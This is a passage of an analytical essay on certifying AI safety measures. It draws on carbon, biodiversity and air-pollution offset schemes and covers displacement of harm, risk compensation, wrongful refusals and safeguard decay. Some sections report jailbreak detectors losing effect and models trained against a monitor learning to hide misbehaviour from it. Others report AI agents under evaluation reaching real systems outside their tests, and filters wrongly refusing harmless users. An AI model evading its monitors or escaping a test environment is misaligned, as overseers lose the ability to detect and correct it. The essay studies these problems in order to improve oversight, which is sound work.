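The boundary is the set of products, people and places for which the reviewer counts harm over a stated period. Companies will usually want to draw it around their own product, where they have the data.

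Suppose the assistants from companies A and B refuse to help an attacker, and company C's assistant then helps. A and B can each truthfully report one prevented case, even though the attacker got the help. If every company counts only what happens on its own system, their certificates can add up to more prevented harm than there was harm to prevent.

A narrow boundary can also make an increase in total harm look like an improvement. The assistant described earlier gives harmful health advice in 2 of every 1,000 conversations, while its competitor does so in 5. If customers tired of refusals take 10,000 conversations a month to the competitor, the first company's monthly count of harmful conversations falls by 20, which looks like a further improvement, but the competitor's rises by 50.

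No reviewer can follow every consequence of a filter, so a workable rule is to include any route to harm that could change the verdict. If the filter beats its required margin by 20 harmful answers a month, the reviewer can leave out minor routes that together couldn't plausibly add 20. The sum excludes reductions that the company arranges elsewhere to offset harm from the filter, because whether they may count is a separate decision.

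### Refused users who go elsewhere

For people who switch products after a refusal, a simple estimate is

**displaced harm = harm prevented here × share who switch × harm there relative to here**

If half of the users who would have received the 60 prevented answers switch to the competitor's assistant, and it gives them a harmful answer 80 per cent of the time, the displaced harm is 60 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 harmful answers.

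The share of users who switch to a competitor is the hardest of these numbers to find, and a developer's preferred figure depends on what it wants to prove. A developer that argues for weaker safeguards because a competitor has none must assume that nearly everyone would switch, but to get the same safeguards certified, it must assume that nearly everyone would give up. A certifier should require the developer to use the same figure in both arguments.

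Carbon schemes have two main ways of estimating displacement. One is to monitor a belt of land around the project. If guards keep loggers out of a protected forest, the loggers may move to the next valley, so the developer forecasts how much forest the belt would lose without the project and subtracts any loss above that forecast from the project's savings. Suppose the project saves 150 hectares, but the belt loses 260 instead of the forecast 200. The project earns credit for 90 hectares. This method has the weaknesses of any forecast baseline, and it misses loggers who go beyond the belt. It also misses extra logging in other countries caused by a rise in timber prices.

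The alternative is a default deduction, a fixed percentage that the scheme takes off every project's savings. It takes almost no work to apply and the developer can't argue it down, but it will be wrong for most projects. A 20 per cent deduction would leave the project above with credit for 120 hectares instead of 90.

For an AI company, the equivalent of the belt is its own other products, including new accounts opened by blocked users and versions of the model that it sells to other businesses. The company already has records of activity on these products and should have to monitor them. It can't see its competitors' records. A regulator with access to several companies' records could check whether similar requests rise at the others when one adds a filter. Until a regulator has that access, a default deduction is more practical for displacement between companies.

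The default deduction should vary by harm. It should be close to 100 per cent for help that a free, downloadable model gives equally well, and much lower for help that only one model can give. The certifier should set the default and let a company replace it with a figure measured by someone independent.

### Risk compensation on the road

A safety measure can also make people less careful. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's work on American car safety rules. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he found evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking somewhat more risk after the rules came in. He reasoned that a crash had become less harmful to the driver. He concluded that more deaths among people outside the cars offset the reduction in deaths inside them, an increase that a count of occupant deaths alone would have missed.

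Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed the finding, arguing that Peltzman had combined different kinds of vehicle and used poor proxies for some causes of crashes. When Robertson corrected both problems, he found, using the same model, that regulation had reduced deaths.

Later studies mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman's. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the harm from it appeared to be far smaller than the protection from the devices. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use from every American jurisdiction and found that belts reduced deaths, though by significantly less than the official estimate. They found no significant support for the idea that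 belted drivers compensate by driving worse.

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes a summary of research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to follow other cars more closely. In NASCAR, compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, although accidents per race rose. Serious injuries fell even though racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to take more risks when they are better protected.

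A more extreme theory, which *Alignment Backfire* (2026) traces to Gerald Wilde's work in 1982, is that people adjust their behaviour to keep their risk at a target level. If that were generally true, seat belts could not have saved lives overall. The road evidence suggests that changes in behaviour offset at most part of the benefit, so a reviewer should look for an offset but shouldn't assume that it cancels the benefit.

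The road-safety text published by Science Serving Society distinguishes the reduction in harm that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour from the reduction that actually follows. If a measure is expected to cut harm by 40 per cent but cuts it by 30, changes in behaviour have offset a quarter of the expected benefit. For a chat assistant, the paired test gives the expected reduction, and randomly assigning users comes closer to giving the actual one.

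### Safer AI systems, riskier work

People may respond to a safer AI system by giving it riskier work or watching it less. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described something like this for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model appeared to be Anthropic's best-aligned so far, meaning it best followed its developers' intentions, but the report rated the overall risk from the model acting against those intentions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

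Part of the explanation was how people used the model. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's staff found it so reliable that they often gave it more access, and checked on it less often, than earlier models. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice. The case doesn't show how much of the risk came from this risk compensation, because the model was also much more capable and so could do more damage when it failed.

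The Decoder reported that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to have changed how they supervise the agent, which may or may not leave them less protected. They may also be setting harder tasks, and the product itself has improved, so these figures can't show that a safer agent made anyone careless.

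Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such approvals with an automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. The decline is better evidence of fatigue or habit than of risk compensation, in which people check less because they believe the agent is safer. A direct test of risk compensation would randomly give some users a safer agent and compare how closely each group checked its agent's work.

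The harm from a supervisor paying less attention depends on how well they were supervising before. Suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous commands in a month and its supervisor stops 80 per cent, so 2 get through. A safer agent attempts only 5, but the supervisor relaxes and stops 40 per cent, so 3 get through, 50 per cent more than before. If the supervisor's success rate had instead fallen from 17 to 5 per cent, the number getting through would have dropped from 8.3 to about 4.8, because the supervisor was stopping few commands to begin with. A certificate for an agent should therefore state the tasks and the level of supervision it covers.

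### When a safety rule lets a supplier do less

Companies can respond to each other's safety work in a similar way. For many AI products, a provider builds a general model and a specialist adapts it for a setting such as hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a minimum safety standard for the specialist alone can make the finished product less safe.

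In the simplest version, the provider raises safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist raises it further to β₁. Each pays the square of its own contribution, so every extra unit costs more than the last. The product earns revenue equal to β₁. If they share it equally, their profits are

**provider: ½β₁ − β₀²  specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²**

Without regulation each contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.50. The other rows in this table follow from the same equations.

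| Minimum for the specialist's product | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

At a minimum of 0.40, the provider can spend nothing on safety, because the law requires the specialist to bring the product up to the minimum. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. A reviewer who looked only at the specialist would see its safety contribution grow by 60 per cent, although the product had become 20 per cent less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

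Setting a minimum for both companies can solve the problem. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Even without regulation, both companies would have liked this outcome, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. His model has one provider and several competing firms, which improve safety by adding training data. Each extra example costs the same but helps less than the one before, so a firm adds data until the next example isn't worth its price. The firm therefore reaches the same total however much the provider supplies. If that total is 100 units, the firm adds 60 when the provider supplies 40, and all 100 when the provider supplies nothing. A legal minimum of 90 units changes nothing in either case.

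Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues assuming quadratic costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The quadratic costs alone seem enough to explain it. A specialist in the earlier model adds 0.25 whether it receives a safe product or an unsafe one, so a provider that cuts its effort normally loses revenue. A weak minimum prevents that loss by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall, which Tsoy's firms would have done anyway. Tsoy's provider can also charge more for a safer model because it negotiates its fee after investing, whereas Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split beforehand.

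Which assumption fits better probably depends on the safety measure. A hospital software company can add more filters if its supplier does less, but it may be unable to remove dangerous knowledge from someone else's model. Neither paper tests its assumptions on real companies, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. In both models, though, a minimum well above what companies would choose raises safety, unless it is so strict that a company leaves the market. A reviewer can best guard against backfiring by testing the finished product and checking whether the supplier has weakened its safeguards since the rule took effect.

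### People whom the filter wrongly refuses

A filter that blocks questions about dangerous doses may also refuse a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. If the refusal delays the parent, any resulting injury is a new harm created by the filter.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can matter when the harm the filter targets is rare. The hypothetical filter described earlier prevents 14 severe responses per 100,000 conversations. If it also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless conversations, it makes about 1,000 wrongful refusals over the same number of conversations. The filter then causes more severe harm than it prevents if more than 1.4 per cent of those refusals lead to equally severe harm.

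Most users whose health questions are refused probably won't be harmed, because they were asking about something unimportant or can find the answer elsewhere. The refusal rate therefore doesn't measure harm. Clinicians could read a sample of the refused health questions and judge how many needed a prompt answer, and the company could ask consenting users what they did next. Other products increase displaced harm but reduce the harm from refusals, since a competitor that helps a refused attacker will often help a refused parent too.

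### Damage done by the test

Testing a safety measure can hurt people. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents under safety evaluation had reached real systems outside the test. Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by such disclosures.

If the company ran the test to obtain its certificate, the damage counts as new harm, including damage to people who have never used the product. Suppose the test does harm equivalent to 84 harmful answers, and the filter otherwise reduces harm by a net 28 answers a month. The filter then needs three months in service to offset the harm from the test. If the company would have run the same test anyway, for example to decide whether to release the model, the filter didn't cause the damage, though someone should still answer for it.

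## Deciding whether a reduction elsewhere may count

With its filter on, the chat assistant still gave 240 harmful answers in April. If the company can't get that number any lower at a reasonable cost, it might offer to remove 240 harmful answers from another of its products, or to pay for safety research, and ask the regulator to treat the assistant's remaining harm as cancelled. This would be an offset, a reduction in risk elsewhere that is counted against a risk that remains or grows here.

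### Proposals for AI

No regulator appears to accept offsets of this kind for AI, and no one seems to have proposed them in detail. Appendix 2 of the EU code treats each systemic risk separately, which rules out one version.

Some people donate to offset their own use of AI. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, a customer who worries about catastrophic risk explains why they decided to offset the $20 a month that goes to OpenAI. The customer considers good alignment research, or policy work that allows more time, much more important than offsets. Nobody's permission to release a model depends on such a donation, so it doesn't set a precedent for regulation.

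In the 2026 World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph suggests that a regulator cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. This is a cap-and-trade scheme, though it is easy to mistake for an offset proposal. An independent evaluation would determine how many permits each developer needs. For example, a developer with strong safeguards might need 50 permits for a run that uses 100 units of computing power, while a careless one might need 200. If the careful developer sold 50 permits to the careless one, it would give up 100 units of computing power and the careless one would gain 25.

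Selling a permit doesn't change the total number of permits, so nobody has to estimate what would have happened without the sale. An offset requires that estimate because it allows a company to cause extra harm in return for a reduction, which has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. Christoph writes that "compute is not harm" and lists "questionable offsets" among the early problems of carbon markets. His argument that imperfect pricing is better than none may be right for computing power, but he does not propose that developers offset harm from one AI system with a reduction in another.

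### What may replace what in English planning

England's biodiversity net gain rules show how much detail an offset scheme needs. They have applied to large developments since February 2024 and to small ones since April 2024. Under the government's planning guidance, *Biodiversity net gain*, the planning authority has to approve a plan for the required 10 per cent gain before work starts, but the new habitat can come later.

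The environment department, Defra, measures habitat in units:

**units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance**

In Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), a habitat's distinctiveness score runs from 0 to 8 and reflects its rarity and species richness. Its condition score usually runs from 1 to 3. Strategic significance raises the habitat's value by up to 15 per cent if it fits a local plan for nature. The metric then discounts new habitat for the difficulty of creating it, the years it needs to mature and, if it is off site, its distance from the development.

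Suppose a developer builds over two hectares of grassland with a distinctiveness of 4, a condition of 2 and no strategic significance. The site was worth 16 units, so the developer has to supply 17.6. A hectare of similar new grassland would be worth 8 units, but suppose the discounts for difficulty and delay reduce that to 4.8. The developer would then need to create grassland on land that had no habitat value before: 3.7 hectares within the same planning authority or natural region, 4.9 hectares in a neighbouring one, where each unit counts for three quarters, or 7.3 hectares farther away, where each counts for half.

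The guidance also sets an order for dealing with harm to habitats. Developers should first avoid harming habitats with a distinctiveness of 4 or more, then reduce any harm they can't avoid. They should compensate only after that, first by improving habitat on the site, then by creating new habitat there, then by using registered off-site units, and finally by buying credits from the government. The planning authority must consider whether the developer followed this order.

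A developer can't replace a rare habitat with a larger amount of a common one. For habitats measured by area, the rules are:

| Distinctiveness of the lost habitat | What may replace it |
|---|---|
| Very high (8) | The same type if possible, otherwise a rare habitat that the authority agrees to |
| High (6) | The same type only |
| Medium (4) | Medium habitat of the same broad type, or anything from a higher band |
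| Low (2) | Anything from the same band or higher |

These rules apply until the developer has made up the loss. The extra 10 per cent can then be any habitat measured in the same kind of unit. Hedgerows and watercourses have their own units, which developers can't convert into anything else, and each kind of unit must increase by 10 per cent. No number of units can offset the loss of an irreplaceable habitat such as ancient woodland. Defra leaves that loss out of the calculation, and the developer has to agree separate compensation with the authority. This compensation doesn't count towards the 10 per cent.

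Credits are priced high so that developers try the private market first. The National Audit Office's *Implementing statutory biodiversity net gain* (2024) gives prices from £42,000 to £650,000 per credit. A developer needs two credits for each missing unit, according to Mondaq's *Biodiversity Net Gain*, so even the cheapest missing unit would cost £84,000.

### Whether the habitat appears

The National Audit Office reports that in 2019 Defra expected the 10 per cent to deliver "genuine gain, or at least no net loss" after allowing for measurement errors, imperfect enforcement and delays. The margin is thin, because a developer who destroys all the habitat on a site and supplies 110 units for every 100 lost causes a net loss if more than about 9 per cent of the new units fail to appear.

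The auditors found reasons to expect failures. Local authorities can choose whether to enforce planning rules, and they had no extra money specifically for monitoring gains on building sites. Natural England, the agency that runs much of the scheme, had a register of off-site gains but lacked complete information about on-site ones. Developers could buy credits before Defra had found a lawful way to spend the income on nature, and Defra doesn't have to spend it on the type of habitat that was lost.

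On-site gains matter most because developers have relied on them heavily. An early evaluation from Wildlife and Countryside Link (2020) found that developers planned the vast majority of their units within their own sites, often as scrub and grassland between buildings. *Achieving biodiversity net gain by addressing governance gaps underpinning ecological compensation policies* (Rampling, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2023) warns that weak governance and scarce resources may undermine the policy's results. The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Fixing the gaps in England's 'biodiversity net-gain' policy* describes research in six councils that adopted the policy early, where monitoring was weaker for on-site gains than for purchased ones. This casts doubt on the assumption that an offset is easier to trust when it is close to the damage.

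The unit is also questionable. *Building for nature*, a research review from the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery, concludes that the metric is a poor proxy for biodiversity in general, and that it lets developers exchange larger, low-scoring habitats for smaller, high-scoring ones. The result can also depend heavily on the version of the metric. *Apples and pears*, a personal blog post by Ashdown (2026), compares four calculations for the same eight meadows in Bristol's parks, with gains ranging from under 1 per cent to nearly 61 per cent. Natural England tells users not to compare units from different versions. A company that could choose between graders for an AI offset could choose its result in the same way.

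### Looser rules since 2025

Defra consulted on changes in May 2025 and published its decisions in April 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). Since 6 August 2026, most new applications for sites of 0.2 hectares or less have been exempt, as have most developments that will last no more than five years (Defra, *Biodiversity Net Gain*, 2026). Neither exemption applies if the work harms a priority habitat on the site. Other small developments may now use off-site units without first trying to compensate on site. Defra also abolished an older exemption for people who build their own homes.

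Defra argues that the size exemption moves effort to larger developments, where nature could benefit most. Bristol Tree Forum, a campaign group, studied 505 gain plans from 59 planning authorities. Its *Small sites, big losses* (2026) estimates that the exemption removes about half of all development sites from the scheme. The share of habitat removed must be smaller, because these are the smallest sites.

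Further changes would weaken the link between a loss and its replacement. In an April post, *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026), Defra announced plans to accept a proxy when developers can't find units of open mosaic habitat, a patchwork typical of old industrial land. It also announced a new way of measuring distance, which will use 48 large areas instead of the current 337 planning authorities, according to Gowling WLG's *Biodiversity net gain*. In the grassland example, a developer who now needs 4.9 hectares in a neighbouring authority might need only 3.7, although the new habitat would be no closer to the people who lost the original.

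The scheme also covers major infrastructure projects from November 2026, but the government has consulted on another exemption, for housing on previously developed land. In *Biodiversity Net Gain*, Hayns (2026), who heads the professional body for ecologists, argues that more exemptions could leave wealthy areas with plenty of green space and poor areas with hardly any. Her members earn money from the scheme, but a national total would indeed not show that disparity.

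### American air-pollution offsets

The American rules are stricter about what a company must do before it may use an offset. Where the air fails federal standards, the *Emission Offset Interpretative Ruling* first requires a large new or expanded plant to meet the lowest achievable emission rate. The statute, available on govinfo, defines this rate as the stricter of two limits: the strictest in any state's plan for that type of plant, unless the owner shows it is unachievable, and the strictest that such plants achieve in practice. The company's other large plants in the state must also comply with their emission limits or be on an enforceable schedule to do so.

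The offset then has to exceed the new pollution. For the pollutants that form ozone, the Clean Air Act's basic ratios range from 1.1:1 in areas that narrowly fail the standard to 1.5:1 in the worst areas. At 1.2:1, a plant that will emit 100 tonnes a year needs cuts of 120 tonnes a year, so total emissions fall by 20 tonnes. The cuts normally have to be in the same pollutant and area, and must be in force by the time the plant starts operating.

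*Appendix S*, the ruling as it stands in the federal regulations, lets an owner earn credit for closing a plant only if the reduction is "surplus, permanent, quantifiable, and federally enforceable". "Surplus" means much the same as it does in the legal requirement test for carbon projects. To earn credit for switching to a cleaner fuel, the owner needs a fallback measure that would achieve the same cut if the plant switched back. AI companies would need a similar rule, because a company that earned credit by moving a product to a safer model could move it back in an afternoon.

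### Conditions for an AI offset

Both schemes limit exchanges between unlike things, and an AI offset should likewise have to reduce the same kind of harm it is used to excuse. Otherwise someone has to decide how many insults equal one dangerous dose, and the company will argue for whichever rate makes its offset cheapest.

Severity needs its own condition because some harms are much worse than others of the same kind. Wrong health advice, for example, could recommend a useless cold remedy or a fatal drug combination. The English table suggests letting a company offset a harm only by preventing one at least as severe. Preventing a fatal error could then make up for an extra minor one, but preventing minor errors, however many, could not make up for a death.

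The reduction should also protect the same people who face the added risk. Someone who lives beside a new factory gains nothing from cleaner air 500 miles away. Users of an AI product may live anywhere, so the regulator has to ask who uses each product and who suffers when it fails.

Someone independent should verify the reduction before the company takes the risk. American plants have to wait for their offsets, but English developers can start building with an approved plan, so weak monitoring afterwards does a lot of damage. The AI reduction would also have to go beyond what the company already planned to do and last as long as the risk it offsets. As with the factory, the company should first have to use the best safeguard that similar products use in practice.

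A ratio above one to one can cover uncertainty that remains:

**smallest ratio = 1 ÷ share of the reduction expected to be real**

A higher ratio of claimed reduction to the increase it offsets can make up for an overstated reduction, unless none of the reduction is real. If a reviewer expects 80 per cent of the claimed reduction to be real, the ratio must be at least 1.25 to 1. If AI offsets performed like the carbon credits that Probst and colleagues studied, of which less than 16 per cent were real, the ratio would have to exceed 6 to 1.

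### Wrong health advice within one provider's products

Suppose a provider sells a hospital two products, a general chat assistant and an app that answers questions about medicines. Each product is used by 10,000 patients, and 4,000 use both. A new version of the assistant is more useful but would give 20 more pieces of dangerous advice a month. The provider proposes to have a pharmacist check the riskiest answers in the medicines app, which would prevent 30 pieces of dangerous advice a month.

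The harms from the two products are of the same kind, and clinicians can compare their severity by reading samples from both without knowing which product each sample came from. Timing isn't a problem either, because the provider can run the pharmacist's checks for three months and have the results verified before it releases the new assistant.

If the errors fall evenly on each product's users, patients who use both will together get 4 fewer pieces of dangerous advice a month, and those who use only the app will get 18 fewer. But the 6,000 patients who use only the assistant will get 12 more. Although the total falls by 10, the offset fails because the people who bear the extra risk get none of the reduction.

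The hospital could give the new version only to the 4,000 patients who use both products. They would face 8 more errors from one product and 12 fewer from the other. That is 1.5 errors avoided for each one added, so the offset could pass. Before agreeing, the hospital should ask why the pharmacist can't check the assistant's answers as well. If there is no good reason, the provider should add that check first and may not need an offset.

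### Catastrophic misuse and research funding

Suppose a new model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses it to start a pandemic, and its developer offers $100 million for research on preventing such attacks. The people protected match the people put at risk better than in the health case, because a pandemic threatens almost everyone and successful research would protect almost everyone. The kind and severity of the harm can also match, provided the money goes to research on pandemics and not to some easier problem.

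The offset fails because the research might not deliver any reduction in risk for five years, or ever. During those five years, the model would add about a 0.5 per cent chance of a pandemic. On the day of release, a reviewer could verify only that the developer had paid for the research. Doubling the payment wouldn't help, since there would still be no reduction to measure.

It is also unclear how much the research would add to what others would have done anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that some safety work makes warning signs less visible, and that companies and governments would have responded to those signs with safety work of their own. Funding such work may then replace effort that others would have made. The essay exempts work that has little effect on warning signs, such as research on verifying treaties. The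 argument is theoretical, but it gives a regulator another reason not to count research spending as risk reduction.

A finished countermeasure would be a more plausible offset than research. The developer could pay for companies that make DNA to order to get better at detecting and refusing orders for dangerous sequences, and release the model only after outsiders had tested the screening. That would meet the timing condition. But the regulator would need to know how much the model raised the chance of an attack and how much the screening lowered it, and nobody has good figures for either. The regulator should still encourage the developer to pay for the screening, but should not permit extra risk in return.

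### The case for flexibility and the case against

The best argument for offsets is that some reductions are much cheaper than others. Suppose $2 million would remove 10 dangerous answers a month from the assistant or 80 from an older product that nobody has improved in years. A rule that forces the company to spend the money on the assistant would result in 70 more dangerous answers a month overall. Offsets can also give companies a reason to look for cheap improvements in places regulators have overlooked.

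This is a serious argument for a regulator who cares about total harm, but it holds only if the regulator can't get the cheap reduction another way. If fixing the older product costs so little, a regulator with authority over both products can require it. Allowing offsets also gives a company that expects to need them a reason to leave an old product unsafe, much as some chemical plants made extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it.

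Consent is harder to fix with better rules. A patient who accepts the assistant's risk in return for its convenience has made some kind of choice, but the victim of a phishing message written with its help has not. That victim has no reason to accept the company's protection of someone else as a justification. Public policy does trade risks between strangers, for example when a city moves ambulances from one district to another, but elected governments usually make those decisions and have to answer for them, while the people affected by a company's offset can't vote the company out.

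The limit on offsets should be firmer when the loss is irreversible. If an offset for minor errors turns out not to work, the regulator can withdraw it and require a new one. But no later reduction can reverse a pandemic, just as no new planting can replace an ancient wood within a human lifetime. English law deliberately sets no rate for offsetting the loss of ancient woodland with new planting, and an AI regulator should likewise set no rate for offsetting catastrophic risk. Offsets make most sense for frequent harms that testers can count, where the same people bear the risk and benefit from the reduction.

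Even then, the regulator should account for the offset in its decision, not in the assistant's safety figure. A hospital that buys only the assistant still gets all of its harmful answers and doesn't benefit from the improvement in the company's other products.

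## Allowing for delayed effects and loss of effect

A certified improvement has to last as long as people rely on it, just as an offset has to last as long as the risk it covers. Testers measure the assistant's filter around the day the company switches it on, but the hospital may use the result for a year or more. An improvement's durability is how long it lasts, which carbon accountants call permanence.

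### Late benefits, fading benefits and later harm

Some safety measures take months to work. If a company retrains its assistant every six months on clinicians' corrections to its health answers, a test in the first month will show no improvement. Other measures work immediately but become less effective, as a filter does when attackers learn to get around it. A measure can also reduce harm at first and increase it later. For example, nurses who let an assistant check every dose may lose the habit of checking doses themselves, and then miss errors when the assistant is unavailable.

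The invented figures below show how far wrong a reviewer would be in each case after multiplying the first month's result by twelve.

| What happens | Harmful answers prevented in month 1 | Month 1 × 12 | Actual total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure prevents 60 a month, but only from month 7 | 0 | 0 | 360 |
| The measure prevents 60 at first, and 5 fewer each month | 60 | 720 | 390 |
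| The measure prevents 60 a month, then a failure in month 12 causes 1,000 | 60 | 720 | −280 |

A test at launch undervalues a benefit that appears later, so a strict certifier would reject a worthwhile measure. The company can avoid this by introducing the measure now and applying for the certificate once the benefit appears, provided it keeps a comparison group until then. Certifying a promised benefit is risky, as with the habitat gains that developers plan in England, although they generally have to maintain significant gains for 30 years.

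When a safety measure's benefit fades, the launch result is accurate at first but later overstates the benefit. Later harm is the most dangerous case because the launch test indicates that the measure makes the system safer, when it eventually makes the system less safe. Testing more conversations in the launch month would only make the reviewer more confident in the wrong answer.

### How AI safeguards fade

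*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of a safety measure losing effect. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and ran it unchanged on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent in nine months.

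More than 27 times as many jailbreaks got past the detector at the end as at the start. A certificate that reported only the share blocked would still look nearly as good as before, because the detector caught 94.5 per cent at the end.

A commercial filter might fade faster or slower than the one Piet and colleagues tested. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and they left out computer-generated attacks and attacks that take several messages. A real filter would probably fade faster without these simplifications. But a company would normally train its filter on more than a month of examples, which might make it fade slower. The timing is also partly simulated, because the researchers sampled each day's jailbreaks according to their popularity on a public website.

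Retraining largely solved the problem in this dataset. Each week the researchers retrained the detector on new prompts that it had labelled itself. With the false alarm rate held at 0.1 per cent, the average miss rate fell from 4 to 0.3 per cent. This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. A completely new kind of attack can fool the detector, and retraining on the wrong label then teaches it that the attack is harmless. A certificate for a detector that changes every week therefore has to cover the retraining procedure and the detector's continuing results, because the version that testers examined will be replaced within days.

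A safety measure can also become more harmful without any attacker, because ordinary users' requests change. Companies usually set a detector's threshold on a sample of harmless requests, so that it wrongly flags only a small share of them. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the same threshold may flag a different share when the mix of requests changes. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of patients' questions. If doctors start pasting in clinical notes full of drug names, it might wrongly block 3 per cent of requests, and the harm from wrongful refusals could triple.

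The company can also weaken its own safeguards. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job, can undo some of the earlier safety training because it adjusts the same internal values. New integrations can bypass a filter. For example, a filter that checks chat answers may not check the emails that the assistant writes once it is connected to the hospital's mail system.

### Training that hides misbehaviour

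Many developers use a monitor, usually another AI model, to look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's answers or written reasoning. They can also penalise the model during training whenever the monitor flags something. Researchers have found that such training can reduce the misbehaviour the monitor flags while making later misbehaviour harder to detect.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks and the monitor catches nine out of ten cases. After training against the monitor, the model misbehaves in 6 per cent of tasks, but the monitor catches only one case in five. Visible misbehaviour has fallen from 9 to 1.2 per cent of tasks, and total misbehaviour has fallen too. But if the company stops every case the monitor catches, the misbehaviour that gets through has risen from 1 to 4.8 per cent of tasks.

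The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies to describe the limitations of their safety measures to the AI Office, and gives the example of training on undesirable behaviour that makes future cases harder to identify. A reviewer can check for this effect with a second monitor that was not used in the training. If the measured improvement is much larger with the original monitor than with the second one, the model has probably learned to avoid detection by the original monitor.

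### The argument that safety measures make failure worse

Three philosophers have made a more general argument about later harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her makes the fall worse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

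1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than without them.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

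It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is implausible. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time. A filter for bad medical advice is probably exempt for the same reason.

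They consider three replies. The first, optimism, holds that failure is not certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect control keeps getting harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if protection kept pace with danger on average, one temporary lapse would be enough for a disaster. Having fewer disasters would not solve the problem either, because the next one would come later and be worse.

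Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that we can limit the damage from failures, as a net would for the climber. They call this mitigation and think it faces the same obstacles. They add that it could backfire if it spread failures over a wider range of dates, because late failures would add more damage than early ones saved. But they concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit their damage, as handles fixed to the rock would for the climber, and that these could be worth having.

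The remaining reply, holism, is that we should care about total harm, not just the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but 2,000 more people survive. Cappelen and colleagues answer that real cases are more complicated, because an early AI disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one. A good safety record might also attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner. Other holists expect people to learn from failures, or think AI's benefits outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn fast enough, and think the benefits are too speculative to rely on.

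The certainty premise carries most of the weight. If a postponed failure would be *k* times as bad as an early one, and the early one is certain without the measure, then the measure reduces expected damage as long as

**chance that the failure still happens × k < 1**

If waiting makes the failure twice as bad, the measure needs a better than 50 per cent chance of preventing it altogether, rising to 90 per cent if waiting makes it ten times as bad. That is a high standard for a weak safeguard on a rapidly improving system, but it isn't impossible to meet.

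The argument also seems to depend on people learning from an early failure. The climber stops after a short fall, but AI companies might carry on after a disaster and have a worse one later. In that case, letting the early disaster happen would only add to the total harm. If Cappelen and colleagues are right that people learn too slowly, their case for letting AI fail early is weaker.

Their argument is therefore a poor reason to refuse a safety measure, but it shows a real risk in certificates. A company might use a certificate issued for a weak system to justify giving a much stronger system more access. The certifier can prevent that by limiting the certificate to a stated level of capability and access.

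### How forest-carbon schemes handle losses

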